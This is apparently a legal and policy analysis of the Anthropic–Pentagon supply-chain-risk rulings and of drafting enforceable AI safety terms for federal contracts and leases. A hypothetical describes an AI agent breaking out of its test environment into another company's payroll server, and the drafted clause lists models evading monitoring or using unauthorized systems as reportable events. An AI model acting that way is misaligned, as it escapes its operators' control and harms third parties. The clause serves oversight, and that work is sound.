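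Finally, Lin held that the designation violated § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read this as covering covert acts, which do not include a vendor's open insistence on a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the statute and its own rules require. It never explained why less intrusive measures, such as no longer buying Claude, would not work. Its risk assessment came from Michael, but the rules call for one from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to contractors.

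The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose its vendors, as Anthropic accepted throughout. Lin did not order the Pentagon to use Claude or hold that "any lawful use" is an unlawful term, so a vendor that refuses the January memo's language can still lose the contract. She also rejected a separate claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. The argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but it does not justify requiring a company that makes military trucks to stop using Claude for payroll.

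### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under FASCSA and upheld it two to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The majority gave the Pentagon more deference because the decision involved national security, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. The judges disagreed mostly about the meaning of "supply chain risk".

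FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that this language applies only to people with bad intentions. The majority held that "manipulate" means only to control skillfully and that "deny" means to decline to allow. Under those definitions, Anthropic's motives don't matter. The company shapes how Claude behaves, and that behavior can deny the Pentagon a use it wants.

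The two courts also saw the facts differently. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority noted several occasions when restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin had considered one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and gave it little weight because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

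Anthropic's evidence that it has no remote "kill switch" did not help it in Washington, because the majority reasoned that the Pentagon will need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic's training determines how each will behave. At the hearing in May, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Being a black box cannot by itself justify excluding only Anthropic, since every rival's model is one too. The majority's better reason was that Anthropic had told the Pentagon there were lawful tasks it did not want Claude to do, while other vendors, according to Hegseth, had never objected.

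According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that any failure to give earlier notice was harmless, because the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, received a response and refused on June 3 to reconsider. The majority also held that the Constitution allowed the Pentagon to act without earlier notice because it needed to act quickly. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the company was excluded for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for that advocacy.

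Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it means subversive acts carried out by deception. A contractor that honestly enforces its published terms does not do this. She also pointed out that whichever vendor replaces Anthropic will know it must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly states that she thought Anthropic fit the definition. It also gives two different reporter citations for the opinion, so the docket number, 26-1049, is the safer reference.

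| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | The government-wide ban, the order to contractors and the § 3252 designation | The FASCSA designation |
| Who can pose a risk under the statute | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive needed? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
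| Notice | Required before the measures | Later notice was enough |
| Result | Measures set aside | Designation upheld |

The D.C. Circuit said it did not disagree with Lin's reading of § 3252, so the rulings on the two statutes are compatible. The rulings on speech are harder to reconcile, but they may differ partly because the courts considered different speech. The D.C. Circuit asked whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for supporting AI regulation, while Lin asked whether it had punished the company for arguing publicly about this contract. Michael's memo gives some support to both answers, because it described the risk as rising when Anthropic insisted on its terms and again when the company took the dispute to the press.

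### Where the appeals stand

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary almost unchecked power over contractors and conflicts with earlier decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by late November. Full appeals courts seldom do, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

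The government appealed Lin's preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit in April, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August decision has since replaced the preliminary order, so the government would need to appeal the final judgment to overturn the August decision. Anyone who plans to rely on her ruling can check the docket for such an appeal.

Unless a higher court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems, but it cannot enforce the wider ban. The September ruling will matter more than Lin's to the next vendor that faces exclusion under FASCSA, because the D.C. Circuit hears those challenges and Lin's ruling does not bind it.

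### Declining to deal and punishing

If a company rejects an agency's terms, the agency can sign with another company. It can also end an existing contract as the contract allows, but not because the company criticized the government. If it believes a contractor is too irresponsible to work for any agency, it can use the ordinary suspension and debarment procedures, which give the contractor a chance to respond. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can also exclude the company's product from its systems, even when a subcontractor supplies it.

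The agency may not order private companies to stop dealing with a company that refused its terms. Neither court upheld that measure, and the government did not defend it. Under Lin's ruling, the agency also may not use a government-wide ban to punish a critic as a warning to others.

The amounts at stake show the difference between declining to deal and punishing. When a government declines to deal with a company, the company loses the benefit on offer, which for Anthropic was a Pentagon agreement worth at most $200 million. But Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. Most of the loss would come from customers other than the Pentagon office that had signed the agreement.

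A penalty of this kind could also make companies accept conditions they would otherwise refuse. Cedar, one of the four invented developers, turned down the federal lease because the site was worth $40 million to it and the duties would cost $60 million. If the government could punish a refusal by scaring away customers worth $100 million, refusing would cost Cedar $140 million, so it would sign. Dogwood has no use for the site, but it would sign too, because losing $100 million is worse than spending $60 million.

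That could tempt an official who cares about safety, but a duty that no developer can realistically refuse is effectively direct regulation, imposed without a vote in Congress or a public comment period. The California ruling makes it risky for an agency to impose such a duty through a boycott. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, FASCSA remains a lawful way to apply some of the same pressure, though only to companies whose products reach government systems.

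### If the government wanted more safeguards

Suppose a later administration requires AI vendors to let government evaluators test each new model they supply. A developer refuses, and its chief executive says on television that the tests are a waste of money. An agency can respond by buying from a competitor. But if the President bans the developer from all federal work and calls its executives reckless ideologues, a court applying Lin's reasoning would protect the developer as Lin protected Anthropic, even if the government had the better policy.

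A developer that refused the terms without objecting publicly would have less protection. The First Amendment covers a company's public arguments, but neither court held that a company has a free-speech right to insist on a particular contract term. A developer that stayed quiet would have to rely on due process and the limits in the statute.

The agency's power to label the developer a supply-chain risk would depend on which duty the developer had refused and whose reading of FASCSA the courts ultimately accept. No court has considered such a case, so the answers below are predictions. They cover the first four duties in the example lease, written as terms of a purchase contract.

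| Duty refused | A risk on the majority's reading? | A risk on Henderson's reading? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | Yes | Probably |
| Give evaluators access before release | Arguably | Probably not |
| Report serious incidents | Doubtful | No |
| Publish a safety framework and keep to it | No | No |

The security duty has the best case under FASCSA because the statute covers what "any person" may do to a product. If a developer guards its weights poorly, a foreign intelligence service could break in and tamper with the next version. The intruder would have the malice that Henderson looked for, even though the developer had none. An agency without access for testing can argue that it can't detect hidden changes, but that argument is weaker if it tests each model before using it, as the Pentagon does. The duty to publish a framework has a weaker case because a developer that refuses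 to publish one isn't manipulating anything.

FASCSA would not help a federal agency that leases land to a developer, because the agency might never use the developer's models and so would have no product to exclude. The agency could only refuse the lease or, after signing, use the remedies in it.

The majority's reading also puts safety conditions at risk. Its reasoning depends on the vendor's control over what a model will and won't do, and safety training is a form of that control. If a developer added a filter against cyberattacks because one agency's contract required it, another agency could regard the filter as a way of denying it a lawful use. Henderson's reading would protect the developer if it had been open about the filter, but under the majority's reading its best protection would be a written contract in which the buying agency had agreed to the filter.

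## Writing terms that can be enforced

An agency that can't punish a company for refusing its terms has to get its results from the companies that accept them. The third duty in the example lease, reporting serious incidents, is meant to alert the agency to dangerous behavior by AI models early enough to act. A judge can't enforce that aim by itself, so the lease has to require a specific action by a specific time and state the consequence of a breach. To enforce the duty, the agency has to show that the tenant failed to take that action on time.

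California and New York already require incident reports, but the requirement is still worth putting in a federal lease. Tillipman points out in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that repeating a legal requirement in a contract can add a remedy, even if the requirement stays the same. The federal government, as landlord, could then enforce the requirement itself instead of waiting for a state to act.

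### One duty, drafted twice

A drafter in a hurry might write:

> The tenant shall promptly report serious AI safety incidents to the agency and shall cooperate with any review.

Suppose an AI agent that the tenant is testing at the site breaks out of its test environment and enters another company's payroll server. Engineers shut it down within an hour, and it does no damage. The agency learns of this four months later from a newspaper. The tenant can argue that the incident wasn't serious because nobody was hurt, that four months was prompt because its investigation was still going on, and that cooperating with a review doesn't mean handing over its logs. Even if the agency wins all three arguments, it would still have to prove how much money it lost, because the clause sets no penalty, and it may have lost nothing.

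A stronger version takes eight paragraphs:

1. The tenant shall report each of the following events if it involves a model that anyone trains, stores or runs at the site: (a) an unauthorized person copies or changes the model's weights, or may have done so; (b) the model enters a computer or account that its operator did not authorize it to use; (c) the model disables or evades a monitoring system, except in a test of whether it will; (d) the model contributes to a death or serious injury. Events (a) to (c) count even if they cause no harm.
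2. The tenant shall report within 72 hours after any employee has reason to believe that the event occurred, or within 24 hours if anyone is in imminent danger. The report shall state what happened, when, which model was involved and what the tenant has done. A full account is due within 30 days.
3. The tenant shall keep the version of the model involved, its instructions and all related logs for one year.
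4. Twice a year, and after any report, the agency or an independent assessor may inspect the incident records and interview the staff who keep them, on five days' notice.
5. Every three months, a senior officer shall make reasonable inquiries and certify that the tenant has reported every such event, or list the exceptions.
6. The tenant has ten days to complete an incomplete report. This period does not apply to late reports or false statements.
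7. The tenant shall pay $250,000 for each day a report is late, for up to 100 days. The agency may withhold approval of further building phases until it receives the report, and may terminate the lease for deliberate concealment. Reporting an event on time is not itself a breach.
8. The tenant shall impose paragraphs 1 to 5 on its affiliates and on every customer that trains or runs its own models at the site. They shall report directly to the agency and give the tenant only the report number.

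The definition lists events because engineers can recognize an event more easily than they can judge whether it was "serious". It also covers near misses. Under California's SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The payroll incident would not qualify on that ground. A broader definition produces more reports, but probably a manageable number. California's complaint against OpenAI alleges more than 80 losses of control during testing, and an agency could read reports on that many in a few weeks.

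The words "or may have done so" are modeled on the Pentagon's standard cybersecurity clause, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), which defines a compromise to include cases where unauthorized disclosure or copying "may have occurred". A contractor therefore can't wait for proof of a theft before reporting. The clause defines "adequate security" much more vaguely, as measures "commensurate with the consequences and probability of loss". That definition can be enforced because the clause also points to a federal standard with 110 controls that an inspector can check one by one.

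The 72-hour deadline matches New York's and the Pentagon's, so a company can use the same team and procedures for all three. The deadline's starting point matters as much as its length, since a company that must report within 72 hours of "discovery" may say that it discovered nothing until its lawyers finished their review. The full account is due later because early reports will sometimes be wrong.

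Without supporting evidence, an agency has little to check an incident report against. According to the text on CounselStack, an SB 53 report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The Pentagon requires more from its contractors, who must submit any malicious software they have isolated and, on request, hand over storage media or give access to equipment. For an AI incident, the equivalent evidence is the model version and its logs.

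Tillipman notes that audit rights are hard to secure when the government buys AI on commercial terms. Those purchasing rules don't bind the government when it acts as a landlord. The draft limits inspections to incident records about models connected to the site, because a right to search the whole company would be harder to defend in court.

A cure period, which gives the tenant time to fix a breach before the landlord can punish it, makes sense for an incomplete report but not for a late one, because the tenant can't go back and report on time. Banks that finance a data center will usually insist on their own chance to fix a breach before the landlord ends the lease. Anyone judging an existing agreement should look for these terms. OpenAI says it could terminate its Pentagon agreement if the government broke the terms, but Tillipman notes that the company has not disclosed the provisions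 on notice, cure and disputes that determine the scope of that right.

Flow-down closes two loopholes. A developer could move its training into a sister company, so the lease should cover affiliates. The text of SB 53 carried by AGORA has a usable definition, which includes any person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" the company. The tenant may also be a data center operator that rents computers to developers. Those developers may not want to describe their failures to an operator that also serves their rivals. Paragraph 8 copies the solution in the Pentagon's clause, which has subcontractors report directly to the Pentagon and give only the report number to the contractor above them.

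### What each remedy costs both sides

An agency that leases land to a running data center has five main remedies. It can terminate the lease, withhold later phases of construction, collect damages agreed in advance, take back money (a clawback), or exclude the tenant from future awards. Each also has drawbacks for the agency, and the tenant will judge the threat by whether the agency can accept them.

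Suppose that hiding one incident would spare the tenant $15 million in losses from delayed releases and lost customers, and that the agency has a 50% chance of finding out. The figures in the table are invented. The last column is the cost to the tenant multiplied by the chance that the agency finds out and the chance that it then uses the remedy.

| Remedy | Cost to tenant | Cost to agency | Chance the agency uses it after finding out | Tenant's expected loss |
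|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminate the lease | $1,000m | $300m | 1% | $5m |
| Withhold the next phase | $40m | $5m | 60% | $12m |
| Agreed damages for 100 days | $25m | Almost nothing | 90% | $11.25m |
| Claw back two years of rent discounts | $8m | Almost nothing | 90% | $3.6m |
| Exclude from future awards | $200m | $40m | 10% | $10m |

Termination would cost the tenant 40 times as much as the agreed damages but would deter it less than half as well. The agency would lose its rent and perhaps a power plant its base relies on, and would be left with a building few other companies could use. No official is likely to accept $300 million in losses over one unreported incident, and the tenant knows it. Increasing the tenant's losses from termination wouldn't help unless the agency's losses also fell. The agency should still keep the power to terminate for extreme cases, such as a tenant that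 sells stolen weights.

None of these remedies is enough alone, since each has an expected cost to the tenant below the $15 million it saves by hiding the incident. Withholding the next phase and collecting damages together cost the tenant an expected $23.25 million, so it does better to report. After the last phase, there is nothing left to withhold, and damages and the clawback together cost an expected $14.85 million, just under what the tenant saves. If more frequent audits then raised the chance of discovery from 50% to 60%, their expected cost would rise to $17.82 million, and the tenant would again do better to report.

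Agreed damages are the most practical remedy for a late report, but courts refuse to enforce an amount that punishes a breach instead of estimating the loss. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), a company that sold dried eggs to the government had them inspected late but was ready to ship on time. The Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreed damages because the late inspection alone could not have caused the government a loss. An agency that wants $250,000 a day should therefore record how it reached that figure, for example $90,000 for an investigation team and $160,000 for checking federal networks that the model might have reached.

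A clawback works only on benefits that the agency can recover as money, such as a rent discount. The agency can't claw back land without ending the lease. The drawback of excluding a company from future awards is that the government would lose one of the few frontier developers it can choose from. Federal purchasing rules also allow exclusion only to protect the government, not to punish a company.

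### How a false certificate becomes fraud

The quarterly certificate in paragraph 5 can turn a breach of contract into a fraud case. The False Claims Act punishes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. If a contract requires a vendor to meet a security standard, and the vendor sends an invoice after certifying that it meets the standard when it knows it doesn't, the invoice is a false claim, even if the vendor delivered everything else it promised. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who signs without checking can also be liable.

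The government can recover three times its losses (treble damages), plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim. If the missing security was worth $2 million and the vendor sent 24 invoices, the vendor could owe $6 million in damages plus more than $336,000 in penalties.

The falsehood must also be material, meaning capable of affecting the decision to pay. The Energy Department's contract terms on AI describe compliance as "material", but that label alone doesn't prove materiality. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that full payment by a government that knows about a breach is strong evidence that the breach was not material. An agency that learns of missing reports and does nothing may therefore weaken a later fraud case as well as its own authority.

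The Act is much more powerful because employees who know about a fraud can sue on the government's behalf. The suit stays secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. An insider whose suit succeeds normally receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with Honeywell Aerospace, the former employee who sued received $375,823, or 18%, plus $350,000 for legal costs. She had filed her suit in March 2022, more than four years before the settlement.

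Honeywell paid $2.04 million, without admitting liability, to settle claims that two of its networks fell short of the Pentagon's security standard from April 2020 to December 2023. The agreement counts $972,628 of that as restitution, so the company paid about twice the loss rather than triple damages. The government also kept its right to exclude Honeywell from future contracts. Nixon Peabody's *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gaps* (2026) notes that the security duty still binds contractors even though the Pentagon suspended CMMC's outside certification stage in July.

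Self-assessment can be badly wrong. The National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) reports that LOGZONE, a Navy contractor, gave itself a perfect security score of 110. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* reports that government assessors gave it –170, on a scale that runs down to –203. An agency that relied on an AI developer's own account of its model security could be misled just as badly.

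In the largest of these recent settlements, Raytheon, its parent RTX and Nightwing agreed in May 2025 to pay $8.4 million. Raytheon's former director of engineering had brought the suit, according to Foley & Lardner's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Reinforces the Enforcement Trend* (2025). The Justice Department says the conduct occurred between 2015 and 2021, but Nightwing only acquired the business in 2024. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that Nightwing took on the liability with the business, which matters for data centers because they often change hands.

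In one smaller case, SecurityWeek reports that the research company MORSE Corp agreed to pay $4.6 million after a whistleblower accused it of inflating its security score, among other failures. In another, the Air Force contractor Aero Turbine and the private equity firm Gallant Capital agreed to pay $1.75 million, and the Justice Department gave them credit for cooperating.

These amounts are small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. A frontier developer with a large federal contract could face a much larger claim, but so far the Act's main value in cybersecurity has probably been paying insiders to report violations. The Act also affects suppliers. Tillipman notes that a prime contractor may be liable if its AI supplier's failure makes the contractor's own material certification false, which gives the contractor a reason to demand proof from the developer.

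The Act fits a lease less naturally because the tenant pays the government, but it also covers false statements that reduce what someone owes. Suppose the rent is $12 million a year, with a $4 million discount for each year in which the tenant certifies that it has reported every incident. A tenant that lied for two years would have underpaid by $8 million and could owe $24 million plus penalties. The discount would also help show that the certificate was material.

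### Who cannot enforce a condition

Most people protected by a safety condition can't enforce it. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug makers had agreed with the federal government to limit the prices they charged certain clinics. A county that ran some of those clinics sued the companies for overcharging. The Supreme Court ruled that the county couldn't sue to enforce the agreements, even though the price limits existed for the clinics' benefit, because Congress had left enforcement to the federal government. People living near a data center, or the owner of the payroll server in the earlier example, would have an even weaker claim under the lease. The server's owner could sue over damage under ordinary state law, but not over the missing report.

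Many contracts rule out such suits expressly. Honeywell's settlement says that it is "for the benefit of the Parties only".

Rival firms have slightly more power, mainly before the work begins. A losing bidder for a government contract can protest if the agency chose a company that didn't meet a mandatory requirement. It usually can't complain later that the winner is breaking its promises, because the Government Accountability Office treats performance as a matter between the agency and the contractor. If the agency changes the contract so much that it becomes a different deal, a rival can argue that the agency should have held a new competition.

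A condition has little effect if the agency doesn't want to enforce it. The main exception is fraud, because the False Claims Act lets anyone with inside knowledge of the fraud sue, including a competitor. Even then, the Justice Department can take over the suit and ask the court to dismiss it.

### Whether contract duties change what companies do

The best evidence comes from employment policy. Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in 1965 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required federal contractors to take "affirmative action" against job discrimination. Companies with at least 50 employees and a contract of $50,000 or more had to write a plan every year, identify jobs in which they employed too few minorities or women, and make good-faith efforts to improve. The duty covered all of a company's sites, including those that did no government work.

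An early study, Leonard's *The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment*, compared more than 68,000 workplaces between 1974 and 1980 and found that minority and female employment grew faster at those the order covered. But contractors may differ from other companies in ways that would have changed their hiring even without the order.

Kurtulus (2015) reduced this problem in *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women* by following more than 100,000 large companies from 1973 to 2003 and comparing each one with itself as it gained or lost contracts. Becoming a contractor raised the share of black women in a company's workforce by 0.041 percentage points and that of black men by 0.040, which together amount to less than one additional black worker per 1,000 employees. The share of white women fell slightly. Kurtulus found that the gains did not reverse in the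 two periods after a company lost its contract, and that progress was fastest in the 1970s and early 1980s, before the Reagan administration cut back enforcement.

Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, found an effect about ten times as large. Using workplace records from 1978 to 2004, Miller compared sites that had never had a federal contract with 36,030 sites that became subject to the order and later left it. The black share of employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the first five years and by another 0.8 points in the five years after a site stopped being a contractor.

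The studies differ so much partly because they compare different groups. If a former contractor keeps the hiring habits it adopted under the order, counting it as unaffected makes the order look weaker than it was. Miller avoids this by using sites that had never been contractors. The black share at the sites he studied was also flat before their first contract, which makes it less likely that they were already changing.

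He suggests the effect lasted because companies had learned to judge applicants better, for example by training personnel staff or developing job tests, and had no reason to stop. His evidence for this is only suggestive, and he can't rule out other explanations. Companies chose whether to seek federal work, so something other than the order may have changed them. The records also cover mainly larger employers and show who worked at each site, not whom it hired.

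More recent data are much less encouraging. Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022), in *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, matched federal contracts to workers' employment records in 19 states for 2001 to 2014 and found no significant effect on the share of minority workers or on hiring. Companies just above the $50,000 threshold for written plans did no better than those below it, and audits made no detectable difference. The researchers' 2022 draft attributes this to weak enforcement, and a 2025 revision describes a gap between complying with the law as written and changing anything for workers.

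The Labor Department rarely checked whether contractors complied. GAO's *Equal Employment Opportunity* (2016) found that the department reviewed about 2% of roughly 200,000 contractor sites a year. About 78% of reviews found no violation, but the department didn't choose sites in a way that would show how common violations were overall. In 2015, close to 85% of the sites it reviewed failed to send in their affirmative action plans within 30 days of a request, although every contractor was supposed to have one ready.

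The government rarely imposed the harshest penalty, exclusion. Miller reports that it had excluded only 43 companies by 2001, out of an estimated 500,000 or more that had held contracts since 1972. It later readmitted about 60% of the 43, after a median of nine and a half months. A contractor therefore had little reason to fear exclusion, much as the tenant in the invented example had little reason to fear termination.

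These findings apply only partly to AI. Checking compliance is far easier with a handful of developers, since an agency could visit each one several times a year. Punishing them is harder, because the government could replace most of its 200,000 contractor sites but might need a particular developer's model. Researchers would also struggle to measure the effect, since they could detect a change of less than one percentage point across tens of thousands of workplaces but not among five companies, especially if all five signed the same terms.

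Miller's result gives some reason to expect that security equipment and reporting systems would outlast the contract that required them, since a developer that has already paid for them saves little by removing them. Monitoring that needs many staff, or testing that delays a release, keeps costing money, so a developer under competitive pressure would have a reason to cut back on it once the duty ended. The failure of audits after 2000 is more worrying for the example lease's fourth duty, publishing a safety framework, because a developer can produce a good document without changing how it trains or releases models. Inspectors should spend less time reading the framework and more time testing whether the developer follows it, for example by trying to copy a file of dummy weights out of the building.

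## How a later administration undoes a condition

Inspections and penalties work only while the government still wants to enforce the duty. The most public way for a later administration to end a condition is to revoke the order behind it. Officials can also end a condition by renegotiating a contract, sending a waiver letter or no longer checking compliance, and outsiders may not find out for months.

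| Method | Procedure | Who could challenge it | How an outsider would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke an executive order | A signature | Almost nobody | The Federal Register prints the new order within days |
| Rescind a rule | Usually public comment and a statement of reasons | Anyone the change harms, unless a statute bars the suit | The agency publishes a proposal |
| Ignore a rule | An announcement, or nothing | Rarely anyone | A press release, if there is one |
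| Renegotiate a signed term | Agreement of both parties | Perhaps a rival bidder | A securities filing, or a comparison of the old and new contracts |
| Waive a duty | A letter from an authorized official | Rarely anyone | Only if someone publishes the letter |
| Leave breaches unpunished | None | Rarely anyone | A known breach brings no penalty |
| Cut the staff who check | A budget or staffing decision | Employees and their unions, over their jobs | Staff numbers fall and inspection reports stop |

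### Orders that ended with a signature

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14141, which included safety terms for federal leases, on July 23, 2025, 190 days after President Biden signed it. Section 4 of the new order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), revokes the earlier one in a single sentence and gives no reason. It didn't have to give one, because the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to explain their decisions, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency under the Act.

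No company had signed a lease under the old order. Under its timetable, the departments were to identify sites by the end of February 2025, then hold competitions and then sign leases (Gibson Dunn, *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites*, 2025). The Energy Department was still gathering information from industry in April. It named its four sites on July 24, the day after the revocation (American Nuclear Society, *Data centers planned at four DOE sites*, 2025). ExecutiveGov (2025) reported then that the department expected to ask for bids in the coming months. The Air Force offered its land in October.

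The revocation removed the duties but kept the benefit. Section 9 of the new order directs the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments to continue offering land for data centers under the same leasing statutes, without any AI safety terms. Revocation alone would not have released a developer that had already signed a lease, because its duties would have been in a contract, so a condition is easiest to undo before the first company signs.

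A duty that rests on an executive order is easy to undo, whether or not companies agreed to it. Executive Order 14110, Biden's broader AI order of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply, to make companies report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found. This was direct regulation, so developers could not decline it. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring these reports every quarter, but it had not finished the regulation when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden issued it.

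### Why one order lasted 59 years

Executive Order 11246, the affirmative-action order for federal contractors, had no more legal protection than Executive Order 14141, yet it remained in force from September 1965 until President Trump revoked it on January 21, 2025.

The Philadelphia Plan, President Nixon's program of minority hiring goals on federal construction projects, had defenders early on. The Senate voted to block it in 1969, but the House refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the plan in 1971. In 1985 Attorney General Edwin Meese wanted President Reagan to sign an order ending the use of numerical goals. Labor Secretary William Brock and the National Association of Manufacturers opposed the order, and Reagan never signed it. By then large companies had personnel departments that knew how to comply, and a federally approved hiring plan gave them some protection against discrimination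 suits.

Most contractors also had little reason to spend money fighting the order, because inspections and exclusions were so rare. A President who disliked it could reduce enforcement without the political damage of revoking it, which is roughly what happened under Reagan. The order is a discouraging model for AI safety because a duty that costs a developer $60 million will attract more determined opponents than one that mostly requires an annual plan, and only a handful of companies will have staff whose jobs depend on it.

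The Labor Department office that enforced Executive Order 11246 also enforced contractors' duties toward disabled workers and veterans, often in the same contracts. The President could revoke the order in a day, but the duties toward disabled workers and veterans remained law because Congress had written them into statutes in 1973 and 1974.

### Rescinding a rule, and ignoring one

An agency that wants to withdraw a rule normally has to defend its decision in court. In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, saying that drivers would detach the belts. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that this was arbitrary, because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court eased the test slightly in *FCC v. Fox* (2009). An agency does not have to prove that its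 new policy is better than the old one, but it must give a fuller explanation if it contradicts its earlier findings or if people have relied on the old policy.

*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020) applied similar requirements to a program that had never been through public comment. Under a 2012 memo, people brought to the United States as children could work and were protected from deportation. The government tried to end the program in 2017, but the Court set the decision aside because the government had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without the other benefits, or how much people had come to rely on the program.

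An agency that publishes standard safety terms for its tenants might therefore have to give reasons for withdrawing them. But someone has to sue, and the plaintiffs in *Regents* were people and institutions that had lost something when the program ended. A tenant that escapes a $60 million duty has no reason to sue, and its neighbors would struggle to show that the change injured them. In the airbag case, the challengers included State Farm, an insurer that pays for injuries in car crashes. Companies that insure against AI accidents might someday make the same kind of claim.

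None of this helped with the AI diffusion rule, because Congress has exempted export controls from that kind of court review. On May 13, 2025, two days before the rule was due to apply, BIS announced plans to rescind it. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS promised a formal notice and that the under secretary in charge told staff not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

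BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May, GAO, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the 2025 announcement was not a final action. The Commerce Department told GAO that it had only "initiated" the rescission and that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a plan to finish the rescission by the end of the fiscal year in September. BIS removed most of the rule in November, about 18 months after the announcement.

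Companies had to guess which parts of the rule still mattered. Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) reports that some had been told they could use the rule's new license exceptions even though BIS planned to abolish it. One speaker at the event it covered said that relying on a website statement over a published regulation was "a really scary place to be." The law firm Pillsbury warned that the government has five years to bring an export case, so a later administration could in theory punish sales made while this one was not enforcing the rule. Such a case would be hard to win because the companies could point to the announcement.

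### Renegotiating with a willing company

A contract stays in force after the policy behind it ends, but the parties can rewrite it. The largest recent example involves the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip factories in the United States. The Biden administration added its own terms to the subsidies, including profit-sharing on large awards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that some awards had been too generous and that his department was renegotiating them.

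Intel's new deal followed in August. The government took about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, paid for with grants Intel had won but not yet received. It also gave up its clawback and profit-sharing rights on $2.2 billion it had already paid. Officials had more freedom to change terms the department had chosen than terms set by the statute. The Act requires recipients to promise not to expand most advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and a Commerce Secretary has no power to waive that requirement in a deal.

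Renegotiation needs both parties' consent, which protects the company from new duties. But when the government wants to drop a safety duty, the company will usually be glad to agree, and the people whom the duty protects have no say. After *Astra*, the Supreme Court's ruling against the county that ran clinics, they would probably have no right to sue either. Outsiders learned the main terms of Intel's deal because Intel, as a listed company, had to tell its investors, but an agency and a privately owned developer could amend a lease without telling anyone.

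### Waivers, unpunished breaches and missing inspectors

A waiver is even easier to hide, because the contract stays the same. Suppose a tenant tells the agency that giving evaluators access to its next model would take engineers away from an urgent release. An official writes back that the tenant can skip the evaluation this time. The lease still requires access to every new model, so anyone who reads it will assume that evaluators have that access.

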